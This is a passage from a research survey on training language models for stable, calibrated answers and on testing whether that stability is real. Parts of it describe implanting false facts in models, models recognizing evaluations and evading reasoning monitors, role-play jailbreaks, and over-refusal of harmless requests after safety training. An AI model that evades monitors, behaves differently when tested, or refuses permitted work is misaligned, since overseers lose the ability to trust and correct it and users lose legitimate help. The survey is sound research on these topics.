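Consistency in this sense allows answers to change, because new information should change every answer that depends on it. If a user says that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, a consistent model also changes the day it suggests for booking the room.

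The paper acknowledges that a model could satisfy the consistency term with useless behaviour, such as answers so cautious that they never contradict each other. It therefore proposes combining the term with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. It also accepts that consistency could make a model rigid on tasks where it should adapt to the context, and calls the boundary between robustness and rigidity an open empirical question. Strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might also encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested.

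### Training the stated confidence instead

Developers can also leave the answers alone and train the model to report how likely they are to be right. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

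Here "correct" is the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. At 90% stated confidence, the total reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p and the model states exactly p, its expected reward is p². The best strategy is therefore to choose the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the full reward, that would earn the model 0, which is less than the p² expected from the best strategy.

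*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses supervised training instead. The model solves each mathematics problem several times. It then trains on the correct solutions as examples of how to reason, and on all the solutions to learn to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct. The paper calls the resulting score verbalized confidence, but the method is a form of P(True), described earlier.

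The comparison method, STaR, trains only on correct solutions. Each cell gives the results for the original model, STaR, and EpiCaR on the MATH dataset.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 3.3% / 3.5% / 3.3% | 0.53 / 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.84 / 0.87 |
| Llama 3 3B | 7.6% / 7.4% / 8.6% | 0.56 / 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3% / 13.5% / 14.4% | 0.54 / 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.49 / 0.42 |
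| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.4% / 38.2% / 42.3% | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.10 / 0.12 / 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.7% / 43.2% / 43.5% | 0.68 / 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.09 / 0.27 / 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% / 49.5% / 49.8% | 0.73 / 0.71 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.18 / 0.13 |

EpiCaR ranked right answers above wrong ones better than either alternative in all six models. Its effect on calibration was mixed, and its ECE was higher (worse) than the original model's in three of the six. The large improvement for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model is less impressive than it looks, because that model was right only 8.6% of the time. Stating 0% confidence on every problem would have given an ECE of 0.09, better than EpiCaR's 0.11.

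### Whether one kind of training helps the other

Training for stability does not automatically improve calibration. Majority-vote rewards can damage it, as the example with 100 questions shows, because they remove the variation that indicates doubt. Matching a frozen copy is safer because the trained copy learns the full set of probabilities, not just the top answer. If the frozen copy puts 60% on an answer, the trained copy should also put 60% on it when irrelevant context is present. This method can preserve good calibration in new contexts, but it cannot correct a frozen copy that is overconfident. Xu and colleagues report only accuracy for their training method, so their results do not show whether it preserves calibration in practice.

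Confidence training has only an indirect effect on stability. The Brier reward and the yes-or-no task both score one answer at a time, and neither penalizes a model for changing its answer when the wording changes. If training raises accuracy on every wording, the model changes its answer less often, because correct answers to the same question match. EpiCaR raised accuracy by only a few points at most, so any effect on stability was probably small. It did make repeated sampling more efficient. In the larger models, ten samples weighted by confidence were as accurate as thirty samples from STaR.

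Pres and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour and accurate self-description should reinforce each other, because a model that behaves predictably is easier to describe. This is plausible, but the experiments above do not test it. For now, a developer who wants both should train for both, using marked answers to train the model's confidence.

### Whether a firmer model still accepts correction

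A model trained to ignore wrong suggestions might also learn to ignore right ones. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, the user preferred a wrong option in both training and testing. The stress tests for Structure-Aware Training also measured resistance to false or irrelevant claims. A model that ignored everything except the question would have scored well on both sets of tests.

Irpan and colleagues' other experiment shows that a model can generalize too far in this way. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep refusing harmful requests when users disguised them, for example as role play. Output-level training cut the success rate of such attacks on one test set from 68% to 3%. But it also made the model answer fewer harmless requests from a set designed to look suspicious, down from 98% to 73%. After activation-level training, the model still answered 95% of these harmless requests,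 but 52% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

Africa and Mani's sycophantic models learned from examples in which the user's arithmetic was always right, and they went on to confirm arithmetic that was wrong. Training in which the user is always wrong could plausibly teach a model to reject correct answers from users. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that someone could use their method to protect false information against correction.

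The obvious remedy is to include examples in which the added context contains good evidence for a different answer, and to train the model to change its answer. A frozen copy of the model can't supply the target answer for these examples, because it reads only the plain question and not the evidence. Developers would need labeled answers or a trusted source, which gives up part of the advantage of training without labels. They would also need to include false corrections that come with citations, for the reason given in the section on pushback.

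## Checking that trained stability is real

Training a model for stability usually lowers its flip rate. This may mean that the model holds its answers more firmly, but the rate can also fall if the model has learned to handle only the rewordings or kinds of pressure used in training, and still changes its answer under others. The model may also have learned to give the same answer even when a different question calls for a different one, much as models rewarded for agreeing with themselves ended up giving one answer to every problem.

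### What optimizing a measure does to it

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for this problem by checking whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave consistent forecasts on related questions. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, paraphrases should get the same probability, and conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' theorem. They then told the models to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together, as a simple stand-in for training on the negation check. The table gives the share of GPT-4's forecasts that broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

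| Prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| Aimed at negation | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |

The increases in the last two columns are five cases each, so they may be due to chance. GPT-3.5 also improved on Bayes' theorem with the same prompt. Still, GPT-4's large gain on negation did not carry over to the other checks.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a program that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts its forecasts to remove the contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency measure could raise its score without forecasting any better.

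### A checking procedure

These results suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Keep whole families of perturbations out of training. If the training used paraphrases and false claims from peers, test the model with misleading sources, reordered options and logically related questions.
2. For each answer, search for the edit that does the most damage, and report the result next to the average.
3. Pair every edit that preserves the meaning with one that changes the correct answer.
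4. Ask an unrelated model the same questions, and look at where it disagrees with answers that have become stable.
5. Write new edits and repeat the tests after every update.

The second step matters because an average can hide many fragile answers. Suppose a tester tries 20 edits on each of 1,000 questions and 1% of the runs flip. Those 200 flips could all fall on 10 questions, or on 200 different ones, in which case a fifth of the answers flip under at least one edit. Random edits can also miss the ones that flip an answer, since 30 runs without a flip can't rule out a flip rate as high as 9.5%.

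Fluri and colleagues compared random sampling with a directed search on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns shouldn't change the program's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In random positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.75 about 0.01% of the time. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produced the largest changes, raised this rate to between 0.08% and 0.2%. For a language model, the paraphrase writer that Yu and colleagues trained could serve a similar purpose, as long as the developer hadn't used it to train the model.

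Suppose 700 of a model's 1,000 answers are stable before training, and a second, unrelated model disagrees with 35 of them. After training, 950 are stable and the second model disagrees with 135. If the original 700 have not changed, the second model disagrees with 100 of the 250 newly stable answers (40%), compared with 5% of the original 700. Training has probably made many doubtful answers stable. The second model may be wrong, though, so someone should check a sample of the disagreements.

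Updates require new tests because even rounding a small model's weights changed many of its answers while leaving its accuracy about the same. The test edits also become less useful once a developer has studied the failures and fixed them, because the developer has, in effect, trained on the test. It therefore helps to know when a test was written. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had constructed after training, and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

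### Pairing two kinds of edit

A rigid model does best on any test that contains only paraphrases. Suppose a model correctly answers a set of questions, including the year the Suez Canal opened. The tester paraphrases each question, and also changes a detail so that the correct answer is different, for example by replacing "Suez" with "Panama". A rigid model still answers 1869 instead of 1914.

| Model | Same answer after the paraphrase | Different answer after the changed detail | Right answer after the changed detail |
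|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 97 | 93 | 85 |
| Rigid | 99 | 20 | 15 |
| Erratic | 40 | 96 | 35 |

On paraphrases alone, the rigid model looks slightly better than the sound one. The last column is needed because the erratic model changes its answer after nearly every edit, so it also does well if the tester only counts changes. The changed detail should be small, so that a model that reacts only to the amount of new wording will fail on both the paraphrases and the changed details. Replacing "Suez" alters one word, while a paraphrase may alter most of the sentence.

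*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to advice about natural hazards. The researchers generated 1,412 questions that engineers and planners might ask, such as how a heat wave could affect the power grid in a particular county. For each question, a search system retrieves five research abstracts, and GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 uses them to write an answer. The researchers then either paraphrase the question or change the hazard, the location or both. The answer should stay close to the original if the question was only paraphrased, but differ if the hazard or location changed.

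After paraphrasing, the similarity scores averaged 0.86 to 0.89 for both GPT-4o and Gemini, but Gemini's answers changed less when the hazard or location changed. Shomee and colleagues suggest that Gemini tends to give more generic answers, which still broadly apply when critical details change. A test with paraphrases alone would have missed this difference between the models.

The two scores are an imperfect test of rigidity. When the hazard in a question changes, the search system retrieves different abstracts, so some of the change in the answer comes from the search and not from the model's attention to the question. The method also doesn't check answers against correct ones. It counts lower similarity after a changed detail as better, so a model that wrote nonsense about the new hazard would do well on that score, as the erratic model does in the invented example.

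### Logical checks when nobody knows the answer

Paired edits work best when the tester knows both correct answers. Fluri and colleagues designed their checks for cases where nobody does, such as forecasts or the judgments of a system that outperforms people. The checks rely on a general rule that when questions are related in a known way, their correct answers must be related in a matching way. For example, a forecaster who gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the answers break the rule, at least one must be wrong, but the check can't show which.

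Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it won't. If the model bought bets at those prices, a trader could sell it two tickets, one paying $1 if the bill passes and the other paying $1 if it fails. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened. The researchers assume a more realistic market, in which prices move as the trader bets, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. With p for the probability of the event and q for the probability of its opposite, it is

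violation = −2 ln [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 1.1, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and the violation is about 0.01. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, so they are also off by 0.1, but their violation is 0.057 because the same gap produces a larger violation when a forecast is close to certain.

The researchers set the threshold for a failed check at 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of questions based on news articles. Random variation between runs may explain some of these failures. But when Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations they had found with paraphrases.

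Whether contradictions predict inaccurate forecasts depends on the check. The most informative check compared the probability that two events both happen with the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Across the models tested, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. These figures compare a small number of models, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that a contradictory forecast is more likely to be wrong than a consistent one from the same model.

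A rigid model can also pass some of these checks. If it answers 50% to everything, its forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 1, and its answers to all paraphrases match. But it fails the check that multiplies two forecasts to get the probability of both events happening, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the model answers 0.5. Using many checks therefore makes it harder for a model to pass with a trick. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random during training, or having an opponent write the ones the model is most likely to fail.

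*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to facts. The researchers asked models to compare 20 dated items two at a time and say which came first. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline can fit all three answers. The researchers arranged the items in an order that fitted most of the answers, then measured the number of conflicting answers as a share of the maximum possible. On the three sets of items, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1% and 10%, and the much smaller Qwen2 7B between 23% and 56%. Lin and colleagues point out that a perfectly consistent model could still be wrong, for example by placing every country at the North Pole.

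### False facts that survive the tests

Researchers can measure how well stability tests detect falsehood by implanting a false fact in a model, then testing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down an offer to join a rival tour, and some were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. They compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, direct editing of the weights that store a fact, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true.

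They tested each fact in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
- **Robustness:** whether the fact survives pressure. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticize a text containing the fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact for four turns.
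- **Internal representation:** whether probes that distinguish true from false statements in the model's activations classify the fact as true.

When the facts were in a system prompt, the model used most of them in related tasks but often dropped them under pressure. Editing the weights worked poorly on all three tests. After fine-tuning on documents, the model used most of the facts and defended them in debate, and the probes classified its activations as true. Giving a fine-tuned Qwen3 32B more time to reason made almost no difference.

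The absurd facts were more fragile. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A developer who tested the model only with physics problems would have thought the belief was stable.

Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model, which had been given 20 false and 20 true facts. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed every invented event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. A successful detection doesn't prove that the model doubts a fact, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected the effect of those words on the model.

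The same tests could help a developer check whether trained stability goes beyond the wording of one answer. If a model reliably gives 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened, it should also give 1969 as the year the canal turned 100.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained on a measure of this kind, fine-tuning Qwen3 8B to adopt any false fact placed in a tagged part of its prompt. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt as its source. For facts outside the training set, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. But the same generator produced the training and test facts, and rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets. This is a reason to hold a whole family of perturbations out of training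 instead of a random sample from one family.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward exactly what the belief rate measures. The model also mentioned the tag less often in other tests and stuck to more false facts when challenged. Its belief rate fell slightly on questions that took the true fact for granted. They caution that the reward made their behavioral tests harder to trust, since a model can learn to hide where it got a fact without believing the fact.

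The researchers therefore added a measure that the reward did not use. The Jacobian lens translates activations in the middle layers into words, and they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but not when the trained models did. This supports the view that the trained models were not internally representing the facts as false. But the lens was fitted to the original model, so it may be less accurate on the trained ones.

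### Models that recognize a test

Stability scores would also be misleading if a model kept its answers only when it recognized a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. The card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

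These findings are only an analogy for stability scores. They concern whether models recognize tests and evade monitors, not whether their answers stay the same under perturbation, so they are not direct evidence that models hold their answers more firmly in tests.

A tester could look for direct evidence of whether stability carries over to ordinary use by making the same edits to prompts that resemble a benchmark and to ordinary conversations of similar length. If 2% of answers flipped in the benchmark prompts and 9% in the conversations, the benchmark would be a poor guide to stability in ordinary use, whether or not the model had recognized it as a test.

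### Who can run the checks

Most of the procedure needs only questions and answers, so an outside auditor or a careful customer can carry it out.

| Access needed | Checks | Who can run them |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | New perturbations, paired edits, logical checks, pushback, comparison with another model | Anyone who can use the model |
| Token probabilities | Logit margins, and searches for edits that shrink the margin | Customers whose provider reveals them, and anyone running an open model |
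| Weights and activations | Probes, the Jacobian lens, weight noise, and searches guided by the model's internals | The developer, auditors with special access, and anyone running an open model |

Testers with access to a model's internals can find weaknesses that random edits miss. Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact from the case, the prediction flipped only if it had been close to 50%. When they instead paraphrased the fact that received the most weight in the model's final attention layer, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped.

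Using one model to estimate another's probabilities can be unreliable. Shomee and colleagues needed probabilities from GPT-4o and Gemini for another of their scores, which measures how much an answer depends on each retrieved claim. Those models did not reveal them, so the researchers had smaller open models estimate the probability of the finished answers. The scores from Llama and Qwen models correlated with one another at about 0.8 to 0.9, but had almost no correlation with those from Gemma and Ministral. Such a score also describes how likely the answer is under the substitute model, which may differ from how firmly the original model holds it.

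Outsiders need two things from the developer that they cannot get by questioning the model. They need to know which perturbations the training used, so they can tell whether a test is new to the model. They also need access to the version from before the training, because they have to compare the two versions to see which answers became stable and whether those answers were right.
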